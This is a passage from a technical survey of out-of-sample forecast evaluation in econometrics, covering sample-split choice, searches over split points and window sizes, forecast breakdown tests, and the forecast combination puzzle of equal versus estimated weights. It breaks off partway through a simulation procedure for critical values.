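Hansen and Timmermann published the reply about specification search alongside Diebold's article. It rests on the simulations described at the start, in which a search produced lucky results far less often on held-out data than in-sample. Inoue and Kilian seem to contradict this, since they found both kinds of test equally open to search.

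The two results differ because they use different critical values. In Hansen and Timmermann's simulations, the larger model has to overcome its own estimation error before it can look better than the benchmark, so it rarely succeeds by luck. Tests of the population-level hypothesis remove this handicap, either with the Clark–West adjustment or with critical values for nested models. Hansen and Timmermann accepted that their argument is much weaker for these tests. The reply therefore supports plain comparisons of held-out MSE, for which the natural hypothesis is finite-sample equal accuracy, but gives little support to held-out tests of whether a coefficient is zero.

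Within those limits, the reply matters in practice, because Inoue and Kilian's corrected critical values require a list of everything the researcher tried, and readers of a published study rarely have one. The handicap applies whether or not anyone recorded the search, though a long enough search will still find a model that does well by luck. Hansen and Timmermann recommended reporting both in-sample and held-out results, because good held-out forecasts from a model that fits poorly in-sample are more likely to be due to luck.

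Data revisions are another reason to test forecasts as a forecaster would have made them. A full-sample test on today's revised figures can show that two series are related, but a forecaster at the time had only the first releases. Inoue and Kilian accepted that held-out tests are well suited to finding predictability that a forecaster could have exploited. This argument supports tests of recorded forecasts or of forecasting methods, but only if the researcher uses the figures that were available at each date. Diebold noted that studies rarely do this, although it matters for most macroeconomic series. The argument has little relevance to financial prices, which are not revised.

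Finally, the researcher may want to test the method itself, as in Giacomini and White's comparison of shrinkage with a sequential search. Hansen and Timmermann accepted this use of held-out tests in the paper where they showed the loss of power. The reply supports tests of finite-sample equal accuracy, for which holding data out seems the natural approach. The full-sample test is usually better for testing a coefficient in a stable relationship.

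### More forecasts or better estimates

A researcher who holds data out must also decide where to cut the sample, and the best balance between more forecasts and better parameter estimates depends on the hypothesis being tested.

Population-level tests of nested models have the most power when the evaluation sample is long. In Clark and McCracken's simulations of inflation forecasts, power rose steeply with $P/R$. Part of that gain came from having more data, because they added forecasts without shortening the estimation sample.

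Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out what happens when the total stays the same. After rescaling MSE-$F$ so that its distribution under the null hypothesis does not depend on the split, they found that the effect of a useful predictor on the statistic is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{1+\pi}}.$$

| $P/R$ | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
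|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the effect | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Most of the gain comes before $P/R$ reaches 3. With 200 observations, raising the ratio from 3 to 9 would cut the estimation sample from 50 to 20 and increase the effect by only about a tenth. The large-sample theory would also become less reliable, because it requires the early estimates to be well behaved. Hansen and Timmermann warned against reading their result as advice to make the estimation sample as short as possible. A ratio between 1 and 3 looks like a reasonable compromise for a model with few parameters.

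This advice does not apply to tests of finite-sample equal accuracy, because shortening the estimation window to gain power changes the hypothesis being tested. A forecaster who plans to estimate from 200 observations should ideally test forecasts based on about 200, even if this leaves few forecasts to compare.

### Detecting a forecast breakdown

A forecast breakdown occurs when a model becomes much less accurate after the period used to estimate it. A test for breakdown evaluates one model on its own, and the best estimation scheme for the test is different from the one that gives the best forecasts.

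Suppose the mean of a series rises by $\delta$ exactly at the cut, and a forecaster predicts each value with an estimated mean. Under the fixed scheme, every forecast is too low by about $\delta$. Under the other two schemes, the forecaster keeps adding data from the new period, so the errors shrink and the average error understates the change:

- The average error is $\delta$ under the fixed scheme.
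- It is about $\delta\,\ln(1+\pi)/\pi$ under the recursive scheme, which is $0.69\,\delta$ when $\pi = 1$.
- It is about $\delta\,(1-\pi/2)$ under the rolling scheme when $\pi \le 1$, which is $0.5\,\delta$ when $\pi = 1$.

The fixed scheme also has the largest standard error. The table shows which effect matters more when the shocks have variance 1 and the mean rises by 0.4. It gives the power of a 5% test that the average error is zero, using the correct standard error for each scheme.

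| Scheme | $R = 100$, $P = 100$ | $R = 50$, $P = 150$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 81% | 69% |
| Recursive | 79% | 62% |
| Rolling | 69% | 41% |

The fixed scheme has the most power at both splits, and the large-sample formulas give the same ranking at every value of $\pi$. Updating the parameters helps the forecasts recover from the break but makes the break harder to detect. The fixed scheme's average error is the mean of the second part minus the mean of the first, so here the held-out test is identical to a standard comparison of two means that uses all the data.

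These figures depend on cutting at the right place. If the mean rises at observation 101 but the researcher cuts after observation 150, the power of the fixed-scheme test falls from 81% to 37%, because the estimation sample includes 50 observations from the new period and there are fewer forecasts to test. The test also detects only bias. If the shocks become more variable but the mean stays the same, the average error remains near zero, and the researcher has to test for an increase in squared errors instead.

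### Searching over split points

When nobody knows the best cut, researchers may try several and report the one that gives the clearest result, which can be misleading. To measure how misleading, Hansen and Timmermann simulated nested comparisons in which the extra predictors were useless and the researcher could place the cut anywhere between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample. The table shows how often at least one cut gave a rejection.

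| Nominal size | One extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

The rejection rates are lower than they would be for the same number of unrelated tests, because neighbouring cuts use nearly the same forecasts. Even so, a 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis at least three times as often as it should. The same problem arises without a deliberate search if several people study the same series with different cuts and only the significant results are published.

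False rejections were most common with late cuts. Even when the researcher searched only between 80% and 90% of the sample, a 5% test rejected more than 10% of the time. When a predictor was really useful, the strongest evidence tended to come from early cuts, which leave many forecasts to test. There is therefore good reason to doubt a predictor that is significant only in a short evaluation sample at the end of the data, unless the researcher has independent grounds for thinking the relationship changed.

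Hansen and Timmermann proposed a test that allows for the search:

1. Compute the statistic for every cut in the chosen range.
2. Convert each statistic to a $p$-value, the probability of a result at least that large if the extra predictors are useless. This puts the cuts on a common scale, since the distribution of MSE-$F$ depends on the split.
3. Take the smallest $p$-value.
4. Compare it with the simulated distribution of the smallest $p$-value under the null hypothesis.

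For a true size of 5%, the smallest $p$-value has to be below 1.3% with one extra predictor and below 1.1% with two. For a true size of 10%, it has to be below 2.9% with one extra predictor.

Hansen and Timmermann's application to US stock returns shows how much the cut can matter. They compared a constant forecast with a regression on one predictor, using monthly data from 1926 to 2010. They varied the start of the evaluation sample between July 1934 and May 2002 and always ended it in December 2010. MSE-$F$ ranged from −6.77 to 2.01, so which model had the lower MSE depended on the starting date.

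### Tests that cover many windows

The length of the estimation window raises the same problem. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Rossi and Inoue (2012) listed the windows used in well-known studies of exchange rates. With monthly data, Meese and Rogoff used 93 observations, Clark and West used 120, and another study used 216. Most studies reported results for only one window.

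Rossi and Inoue saw two risks in this practice. A researcher who tries many windows and reports the best will reject true hypotheses too often. One who tries only a single window may miss real predictive ability, for example because the window is so long that it mixes data from before and after a break. Correcting for the search addresses the first risk, and combining results from many windows can also help with the second.

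Their approach is to compute a standard test statistic for every window length in a range, for which they recommend 15% to 85% of the sample. With 400 monthly observations, that means windows of 60 to 340 months. The researcher then uses one of two summaries:

- The largest absolute value of the statistic, which corresponds to reporting the most favourable window.
- The average absolute value, which gives every window equal weight and suits a researcher with no prior view about the best length.

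Each summary has its own critical values, which account for the number of windows and the correlation between results from different windows. The null hypothesis is equal accuracy at every window length, and the alternative is a difference at some length.

Rossi and Inoue's approach applies more widely than Hansen and Timmermann's test, which covers recursive comparisons of nested linear models. It allows all three estimation schemes and both nested and non-nested models, and they also adapt it to tests of bias and efficiency. Their main theory assumes that the windows grow in proportion to the sample, as in West's work, but they also provide versions for short, fixed-length windows.

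Rossi and Inoue allowed for many windows when they compared economic models of exchange rates with the random walk. They found stronger evidence for the economic models than earlier studies had found with one window. In several cases the improvement appeared with short windows. They suggested that unstable relationships might explain this, since old data would then do more harm than good.

Diebold objected that such corrections reduce power further, beyond the loss from splitting the sample. They do have less power than a test that uses the best window, fixed in advance, but few researchers know which window that is. A more serious limitation is that a forecaster can't learn from a rejection which window to use. Rossi and Inoue treat the window length as a nuisance that should not affect the conclusion, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model has any predictive ability.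 A forecaster who has to commit to one window needs a test of the method with that window.

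## Equal weights against estimated weights: 1969 to 2016

A forecaster who can't tell which of two forecasts is better can average them, and the average may beat both. In Clark and West's output example, the simple average had a lower MSE than either model. But a simple average gives both forecasts the same weight even when one is more accurate. The forecaster could estimate better weights from past errors, though this adds estimation error.

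### The best weight for two forecasts

The usual starting point is a 1969 article by John Bates and Clive Granger, which, according to Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts*, most of the field regards as its founding work. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$. The combination weight $\eta$ is the share given to the first forecast. The combined error is $\eta e_1 + (1-\eta)e_2$, so the MSE is

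$$\eta^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-\eta)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2\eta(1-\eta)\sigma_{12}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\eta^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. If $D$ stands for this variance, the MSE at any other weight is

$$\text{MSE}(\eta) = \text{MSE}(\eta^*) + D\,(\eta - \eta^*)^2.$$

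Suppose the error variances are 1.0 and 1.2 and the covariance is 0.6. Then $D = 1.0$ and $\eta^* = 0.6$. The MSE is 0.84 at the best weight and 0.85 at equal weights, compared with 1.0 for the better forecast alone. The simple average therefore achieves nearly all of the possible improvement.

The best weight can also lie outside the range from zero to one. If the covariance were 1.05 instead of 0.6, $\eta^*$ would be 1.5, so the second forecast would get a weight of −0.5. Its errors would be so similar to the first forecast's that it would be most useful as a guide to what the first forecast gets wrong. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that the best weight falls outside this range when the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

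Forecasters don't know the true variances and covariance, so they estimate them from past errors. Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that using these estimates amounts to a least-squares regression of the outcome on the forecasts, with coefficients that must sum to one. With two forecasts, that leaves one coefficient to estimate.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Estimated weights often don't beat equal weights on held-out data, which is surprising because least squares with one or two coefficients usually works well. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Bates and Granger noticed the problem in 1969. In *Combining forecasts*, a review of the first twenty years of research, Clemen (1989) concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well relative to more complex ones.

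Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors for each country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression. Combinations of these forecasts often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the simple average, responded least to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain if the data behave the same way over time, because past accuracy should then be a useful guide to the weights.

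The puzzle also appears in forecasts made by people. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, took forecasts of US output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and formed all 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common. Elliott estimated each group's weights on the first two thirds of the quarters and scored the combinations on the rest. Equal weights did better than estimated weights in 64% of the groups.

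Some of these groups had only ten quarters of data for estimating two weights. In *Combining Forecasts*, a major revision of the same paper, Elliott and Liao (2025) required more than 40 common quarters, and equal weights then won in only about half of 6,648 groups. One would expect this change if estimation error explained the earlier advantage of equal weights. However, the two comparisons also cover different years, and the groups overlap so heavily that their number greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

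Equal weights tend to forecast better than estimated weights, but this puzzle has exceptions. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (Zischke, Martin and colleagues, 2022) cites three studies as evidence that estimated weights can do better. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the three, a 2013 study by Genre and co-authors, as evidence for equal weights.

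### How much data an estimated weight needs

The worked example shows how equal weights can win although they are not the best weights. If the forecaster estimates $\eta$ from $R$ independent periods, the estimate $\hat\eta$ has a variance of about $\text{MSE}(\eta^*)/(R\,D)$. The formula for the MSE multiplies squared mistakes in the weight by $D$, so $D$ cancels and the average cost of estimation is

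$$D \times \frac{\text{MSE}(\eta^*)}{R\,D} = \frac{0.84}{R}.$$

Using equal weights instead of the best weight raises the expected loss by 0.01, whatever the value of $R$. Estimated weights therefore do better on average only when $R$ exceeds about 84, which is 21 years of quarterly data. At that point the standard error of $\hat\eta$ is 0.1, the same as the distance between the best weight and one half.

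The trade-off is the same as with nested models. Equal weights correspond to the smaller model, because fixing $\eta$ at one half removes the only parameter to estimate.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much the forecasts differ in accuracy. If the second forecast's error variance were 2.0 instead of 1.2, the best weight on the first forecast would be 0.78, and equal weights would raise the combined forecast's error variance by 0.14 above its minimum. Estimated weights would then need fewer than ten periods of data to outperform equal weights.

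Bates and Granger also suggested a compromise, which ignores the covariance and uses the weight $\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, so that each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. In the original example this gives 0.545 instead of 0.6, which is slightly wrong but much easier to estimate. The table shows large-sample approximations to the expected MSE of each method when the errors are normally distributed.

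| $R$ | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring the covariance | Estimated, using the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 50 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| 84 | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| 200 | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 400 | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.842 |

Ignoring the covariance is the best choice for samples of about 25 to 220 periods, which includes most quarterly macroeconomic data sets. The differences are small, though, and a forecaster who used equal weights at every sample size would lose at most about 1%.

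### Noise in the estimated weights

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. Their argument is simplest when equal weights really are the best, so that $\eta^* = 1/2$. Let $\hat y^{\,\eta}$ be the combined forecast with weight $\eta$. As *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* presents the result, the difference between the two MSEs in the evaluation sample is then

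$$\text{MSE}(\tfrac12) - \text{MSE}(\hat\eta) \;\approx\; -\frac1P\sum_t\left(\hat y_t^{\,\hat\eta} - \hat y_t^{\,1/2}\right)^2 \;\le\; 0.$$

The right-hand side is the penalty that Clark and West remove when they compare nested models. Estimating the weights cannot improve the combined forecast here, so any departure from one half only adds noise.

Smith and Wallis supported this explanation with a small simulation and a re-examination of Stock and Watson's study of forecasts from leading indicators. They concluded that the effect of estimating the weights is not large but is enough to explain the puzzle. In the leading-indicator study, the advantage of the simple average was too small to matter in practice. They also supported the advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights.

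Claeskens and colleagues ran a closely related simulation a million times for each setting. Each value of their series depended on the previous two values plus a shock with variance 1. One forecast used only the latest value, and the other used only the value before it. Both forecasts used the true autocorrelations, so only the weight had to be estimated, from 30 observations.

When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the weight with the covariance raised the MSE by 3.5% to 4%. The formula above gives about the same increase, $1/28$ or 3.6%, because 30 observations provide 28 pairs of forecast errors. Ignoring the covariance kept the increase to about 1% or less.

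The next table covers cases where one forecast was usually better. The coefficient on the latest value was 0.5 in all of them, and the first column gives the coefficient on the value before it.

| Second coefficient | Average estimated weight on the first forecast | MSE, equal weights | MSE, ignoring the covariance | MSE, using the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |
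| −0.7 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| −0.1 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

Estimated weights do better than equal weights when the best weight is far from one half, as in the first and fourth rows. In the second row, equal weights tie with the weights that use the covariance. The break-even formula gives 27 periods there, almost exactly the number of error pairs available. The formula therefore seems reliable even in samples this short, at least when the data-generating process is stable.

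### Bias and variance when weights are random

The usual derivation of $\eta^*$ treats the weight as a fixed number. Claeskens and colleagues argue that this assumption is the source of the puzzle, because an estimated weight is random. They derived the mean and variance of the combined forecast treating the weight as random from the start.

They found that a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased. If $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the two forecasts, the bias is

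$$\operatorname{cov}(\hat\eta,\ \hat y_1 - \hat y_2).$$

The covariance between the estimated weight and the gap between the forecasts is likely to differ from zero because forecasters usually estimate the weights and the forecasts from the same data. Suppose the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.2. The bias is then 0.02, and its square adds only 0.0004 to the MSE.

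The variance matters more. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts and averages $\eta^*$, the MSE is

$$\text{MSE}(\eta^*) + D\operatorname{var}(\hat\eta),$$

which is the same cost as in the break-even calculation. In general there are further terms, and if the weights and forecasts have a skewed joint distribution, $\eta^*$ is no longer even the right average weight to aim for. So nothing guarantees that an "optimal" combination beats equal weights, or even the best single forecast.

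This theory is more general than Smith and Wallis's argument, but the extra generality made little difference in the simulations. The squared bias was negligible in every case, and the added variance accounted for most of the loss from using the covariance.

### How little there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gain from the best weights is small. With $m$ forecasts and stable, well-behaved errors, estimating the weights over $R$ periods raises the MSE by a fraction of about $(m-1)/R$. For three forecasts and 100 periods, that is about 2%. Elliott therefore asked how much the best weights could improve on equal weights.

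Equal weights are best whenever all rows of the forecast errors' covariance matrix have the same sum, which means that every forecast's error has the same covariance with the average error. Two forecasts with equal error variances satisfy this condition whatever their correlation. Feng and colleagues call an equivalent condition the "Golden Criterion" and write that earlier researchers had missed it, although Elliott stated it in 2011. The contribution of Feng and colleagues is to use it as a guide to how far a forecaster should pull estimated weights towards equality.

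To find the largest possible gain, Elliott assumed that all the forecasts have equal error variances, that no two forecasts' errors are negatively correlated, and that no best weight is negative. The survey data somewhat support the first two assumptions. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had a negative estimated correlation, few had correlations below 0.4, and most had similar error variances.

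Under these assumptions, equal weights can raise the MSE by at most 11% with three forecasts and 25% with four. The worst case for three forecasts occurs when two have uncorrelated errors and the third's error has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. If each error has variance 1, the best combination averages the first two forecasts, ignores the third and has an MSE of 0.50, compared with 0.56 for equal weights. Even in this case, estimated weights have a lower MSE on average only with more than 18 periods of data. If the first two errors have a correlation of 0.4, the largest increase in MSE from equal weights falls below 5%, and estimated weights need about 42 periods to do better.

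The possible gain rises with the number of forecasts. It is largest when a few forecasts have unrelated errors and the rest are near copies of one another, because a simple average then gives most of the weight to the copies. Elliott and Liao consider such cases unlikely. They drew correlation matrices at random from those that met their conditions, and most of the possible gains were below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 periods, the added error from estimating the weights would exceed nearly all of these gains. However, random matrices may not resemble the correlations between real forecasts, so the result doesn't show how often small gains occur in practice.

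Since the worst cases call for a simple average of some of the forecasts, Elliott suggested choosing the subset whose average had done best in the past. The table compares this method with the other two for the survey's groups of three forecasters.

| Method | Best of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 28% | 59% |
| Equal weights | 45% | 29% |
| Best subset average | 27% | 12% |

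Equal weights performed best most often, but choosing a subset was the safest method. A forecaster who mainly wants to avoid bad results may reasonably prefer a subset.

### Outcomes that are hard to predict

The best weights can be far from equal and still bring almost no gain over equal weights. In a companion paper, *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) divided each forecast error into an unpredictable shock that affects every forecast equally and a part specific to that forecast. The weights sum to one, so no choice of weights can reduce the shared shock.

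In the worked example, adding a shared shock with variance 4 to both errors leaves the best weight at 0.6 and its gain over equal weights at 0.01. But the lowest possible MSE rises from 0.84 to 4.84, which also raises the error added by estimating the weight. Estimated weights then need about 484 periods, or 121 years of quarterly data, to outperform equal weights.

Elliott also simulated three forecasts whose best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, starting with 40 observations for estimation and adding one each period. When the shared shock had a standard deviation of 1, equal weights had an MSE 26% higher than estimated weights. At a standard deviation of 4, the two had almost the same MSE, yet a test using all 80 observations still rejected equal weights 36% of the time. As with nested models, a correct rejection doesn't show that a forecaster should estimate the parameter.

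More of the outcome is usually unpredictable at longer horizons, so equal weights should do relatively better there. Elliott checked this with three simple forecasting methods and seven US macroeconomic series. For unemployment, equal weights had an MSE 14% higher than estimated weights one quarter ahead, but only 3% higher four quarters ahead. For output, equal and estimated weights tied one quarter ahead, but estimated weights had an MSE about 15% higher four quarters ahead. Most of the other series followed the same pattern, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

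### Unstable weights and estimated models

Some of these losses look too large for the simple calculation to explain. For consumption four quarters ahead, estimated weights had an MSE 36% higher than equal weights. With three forecasts and independent errors, the calculation gives a loss that large only if the weights are estimated from about six periods, but Elliott used at least a quarter of each series. Overlapping forecasts make the weights noisier than the calculation assumes. The difference could also be due to chance, or the best weights may have changed over time.

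Instability would also fit Stock and Watson's finding that combinations did best when they paid little attention to recent accuracy. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002), by Hendry and Clements, examines series whose average level shifts suddenly. A previously inferior model may become the best after a shift, so keeping every forecast in a simple average can be sensible. Weights estimated before the shift would favour the wrong model, and more data from the old period would not help. The explanations based on noise and small gains show that equal weights can win even without such shifts, but not that estimation error alone accounts for every case.

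Smith and Wallis, Claeskens and colleagues, and Elliott also leave out parameter estimation error in the individual forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues gave their simulated forecasters the true coefficients, and Elliott's bounds take the covariance matrix of the forecast errors as given. This is reasonable for survey forecasts, which a researcher receives as recorded numbers.

It is less reasonable when the forecaster also estimates the models. A forecaster who computes combination weights from in-sample errors will tend to give too much weight to models with many parameters, because of overfitting. Zischke and colleagues later argued that when forecasters estimate the models first and the weights afterwards, error in the models matters more in large samples than error in the weights.

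## Testing combined forecasts on held-out data: 2022 to 2026

Forecasters usually combine models in two steps. They estimate each model separately, then choose the weights while holding the estimated models fixed. In one-step combination, they choose the weights and the models' parameters together to minimize the loss of the combined forecast. In 2022 and 2023, econometricians at Monash University argued that the two-step method explains the forecast combination puzzle, which is that estimated weights often fail to beat equal ones.

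### What the second step can't undo

Suppose each value of a series is 0.4 times the previous value, minus 0.4 times the value before that, plus a shock with variance 1. One model uses only the latest value, $y_t$, and the other uses only the value before it, $y_{t-1}$.

With unlimited data, a two-step forecaster gets coefficients of 0.286 and −0.286. Each model has an MSE of 1.19, and the best weight is exactly one half. The combined forecast is $0.143\,y_t - 0.143\,y_{t-1}$, with an MSE of 1.12.

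A one-step forecaster can choose coefficients of 0.8 and −0.8 with equal weights. Neither model would forecast well alone, but their average is $0.4\,y_t - 0.4\,y_{t-1}$, which is the best possible forecast and has an MSE of 1.00.

Many other choices of weight and coefficients give the same forecast, so the one-step weight can't be interpreted on its own here. In effect, the forecaster has estimated a single regression on both predictors. A two-step forecaster could also reach this forecast by dropping the rule that weights must sum to one and giving each model a weight of 1.4. At least for simple regressions like these, one-step combination gains by being more flexible, and forecasters can get that flexibility without joint estimation.

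### Noise from the models and noise from the weights

In the same example, if the forecaster's estimate of the first coefficient is off by 0.02, the combined MSE rises or falls by about 0.005, depending on the direction of the error. If the weight is off by 0.02, the MSE rises by only 0.0001.

The difference arises because the forecaster chose the weight to minimize the combined loss but chose each model's coefficients to minimize that model's own loss. The combined loss is therefore flat in the weight at its best value, but it still slopes in the coefficients at their chosen values. Both kinds of estimate have errors of order $1/\sqrt R$. Errors in the coefficients change the combined loss in proportion to their size, while an error in the weight changes it only in proportion to the error's square, which is of order $1/R$.

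Zischke and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022 for combinations of distributional forecasts, which give a probability for every possible outcome. In large samples, the variation in a two-step combination's performance comes entirely from the estimated models. Replacing the estimated weights with their limiting values makes no difference of order $1/\sqrt R$. One-step performance varies only by order $1/R$, because the loss is flat in every direction at its limiting parameters. Quadrupling the estimation sample therefore roughly halves the spread of two-step performance and cuts the one-step spread to about a quarter. This comparison requires the two methods to have different limiting parameters, and Zischke and colleagues leave the case of equal limits to future research.

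They present the result as opposed to Claeskens and colleagues' finding that estimated weights add bias and variance, but the two are compatible. Estimating the weight in the previous section's example increased the expected loss by $0.84/R$. This increase is of order $1/R$, so it doesn't appear in a theory of order $1/\sqrt R$. A forecaster who compares equal with estimated weights normally applies both to the same estimated models. If equal weights are close to the best ones, the noise from estimating the models is nearly the same on both sides and cancels. The small increase in loss from estimating the weights can then determine which combination does better, as Smith and Wallis argued.

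In simulations, Zischke and colleagues combined a model of a series' changing mean with a model of its changing variance. They used estimation samples of 500 to 2,000 observations and ran 1,000 replications. One-step combinations had better expected performance throughout. When they used the same measure for estimation and evaluation, fixing the weight at its limiting value made almost no difference, as the theory predicts.

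They then combined the same two models to forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 index. They measured accuracy with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher scores are better. They also used a version that measures accuracy within the worst 20% of returns and otherwise counts only the total probability given to the remaining 80%. The table shows average scores for combinations estimated and evaluated with the same measure. The 95% intervals reflect only error in the estimated parameters.

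| Evaluation period | Measure | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Log score | 3.289 (3.278 to 3.295) | 3.186 (3.172 to 3.198) |
| 2017–2021 | Worst 20% | 0.126 (0.063 to 0.136) | 0.117 (0.108 to 0.122) |
| January–June 2020 | Log score | 2.085 (1.972 to 2.139) | 1.739 (1.613 to 1.827) |
| January–June 2020 | Worst 20% | 0.166 (−0.293 to 0.180) | 0.043 (−0.035 to 0.087) |

A difference of 0.103 in the log score means that the one-step forecast assigned about 11% more density to the outcome on a typical day. The advantage is clear for the log score but not for the worst returns, where the one-step intervals are several times wider even though the forecasters had more than 7,000 days of data. For 2017 to 2021, the highest score for the worst 20% of returns was 0.131, from a two-step combination estimated with a measure that focuses on the worst 10%. The theoretical advantage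 in precision can therefore take a very long sample to appear when the measure depends on rare events.

### A test of equal weights

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, by David Frazier, Ryan Covey, Gael Martin and Donald Poskitt (2023), shifts the focus from how combinations perform to how that performance is tested. Earlier explanations of the puzzle mostly concerned averages of point forecasts judged by squared error. The paper's explanation also covers distributional forecasts and any sufficiently smooth loss function.

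The test's one-sided null hypothesis is that a benchmark combination with fixed weights is at least as accurate as the combination with estimated weights. As in the Diebold–Mariano test, the researcher divides the average loss difference (the benchmark's loss minus the other combination's) by its standard error, and rejects the null at the 5% level if the ratio exceeds 1.645.

Frazier and colleagues use the fixed scheme to separate estimation error from chance variation in the evaluation sample. They say that similar results hold under West's recursive updating but are harder to interpret.

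Their main theorem describes what happens when the benchmark weight is close to the best one. Let the gap between them be $\delta/T^{\xi}$, where $T = R + P$ is the total sample. If $\xi$ is zero, the gap is fixed. If $\xi$ is positive, the gap shrinks as the sample grows, and a larger $\xi$ means that it shrinks faster. As with the shrinking coefficients in Clark and McCracken's work, this is a device for studying small effects. The theorem has three cases:

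- If $\xi < 1/4$, the test rejects the benchmark with a probability that approaches 1. (For this case, the theorem also requires the loss to have a slope at the benchmark weight.)
- If $\xi = 1/4$, the rejection rate can be above or below the intended one, depending on $\delta$.
- If $\xi > 1/4$, the rejection rate approaches zero, whatever size the researcher chose.

The boundary at one quarter follows from the curved shape of the loss. A weight that misses the best one by $\delta/T^\xi$ raises expected squared error by $D\delta^2/T^{2\xi}$, where $D$ is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. The test multiplies the average loss difference by $\sqrt P$, which is proportional to $\sqrt T$. The product is therefore proportional to

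$$T^{1/2 - 2\xi},$$

which grows if $\xi < 1/4$ and vanishes if $\xi > 1/4$. A linear loss would have put the boundary at one half, the usual value in statistics.

### The missing standard error

This derivation leaves out the standard error, which also depends on the gap. Write $\delta_T$ for the gap, $g$ for the difference between the two models' errors and $e^*$ for the error of the best combination. Under squared error, the loss difference between the benchmark and the best combination is

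$$(e^* + \delta_T\, g)^2 - e^{*2} = 2\delta_T\, g\,e^* + \delta_T^2 g^2.$$

When the gap is small, the standard deviation of this quantity is nearly proportional to $\delta_T$, and its average is proportional to $\delta_T^2$. If the researcher computes the standard error from the loss differences, as in the Diebold–Mariano test, the ratio of the average to its standard error is proportional to $\sqrt P\,\delta_T$. This ratio grows when $\xi < 1/2$, so the boundary is at $\xi = 1/2$.

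*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* proves that $\sqrt P$ times the average loss difference vanishes when $\xi > 1/4$. This rules out rejections only if the estimated variance stays above some positive level. It doesn't here because, as with nested models, the two combined forecasts become identical when the gap closes. So the theorem is correct about the loss difference before it is divided by its standard error, but it makes the standard test look weaker than it is.

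Even if the theorem holds as stated, it doesn't support everything the paper concludes from it. The introduction says that the usual tests have "*no power* against a large class of alternatives", including fixed weights. But a fixed gap is the case $\xi = 0$, and under the theorem the test eventually detects such a gap. The failure applies to gaps that shrink quickly as the sample grows. Detecting a particular gap can still take a lot of data.

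### A limit that isn't normal

With squared error, a little algebra shows why the test behaves oddly near the best weight. Hold the two estimated models fixed, and let $\hat\eta_P$ be the weight that would have worked best in the evaluation sample. The MSE in that sample is a parabola with its lowest point at $\hat\eta_P$, so

$$\text{MSE}(\tfrac12) - \text{MSE}(\hat\eta) = \hat D\left[\left(\tfrac12 - \hat\eta_P\right)^2 - \left(\hat\eta - \hat\eta_P\right)^2\right],$$

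where $\hat D$ is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights win if one half happens to be closer to $\hat\eta_P$ than the estimated weight is. If one half really is the best weight and $R = P$, they win about 65% of the time.

In that situation, both squared distances shrink in inverse proportion to the sample size. Frazier and colleagues therefore multiply the average loss difference by $P$ instead of $\sqrt P$. The scaled difference approaches the difference between two squared quantities, each built from normal variables, and this limit isn't normal. The boundary for detecting a gap also moves to $\xi = 1/2$.

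This closely resembles comparing nested models, with equal weights as the smaller model. The MSE-$F$ statistic also multiplies the average loss difference by $P$ and has a non-normal limit. The new complication is that the forecaster has estimated the models as well as the weights, which moves the best weight slightly.

No table of critical values can cover every application, because the limit depends on the loss, the models and the way the forecaster combines them. Frazier and colleagues simulate the values instead:

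1. Estimate how much the slope of the held-out loss with respect to the weights varies by chance, and how much the models' parameters vary.
2. Estimate the curvature of the loss in the weights, $\mathcal M_{\eta\eta}$, and the effect of the models' parameters on its slope, $\mathcal M_{\eta\gamma}$.
3. Draw normal variables $X$ and $Z$ with the variances from step 1, and compute
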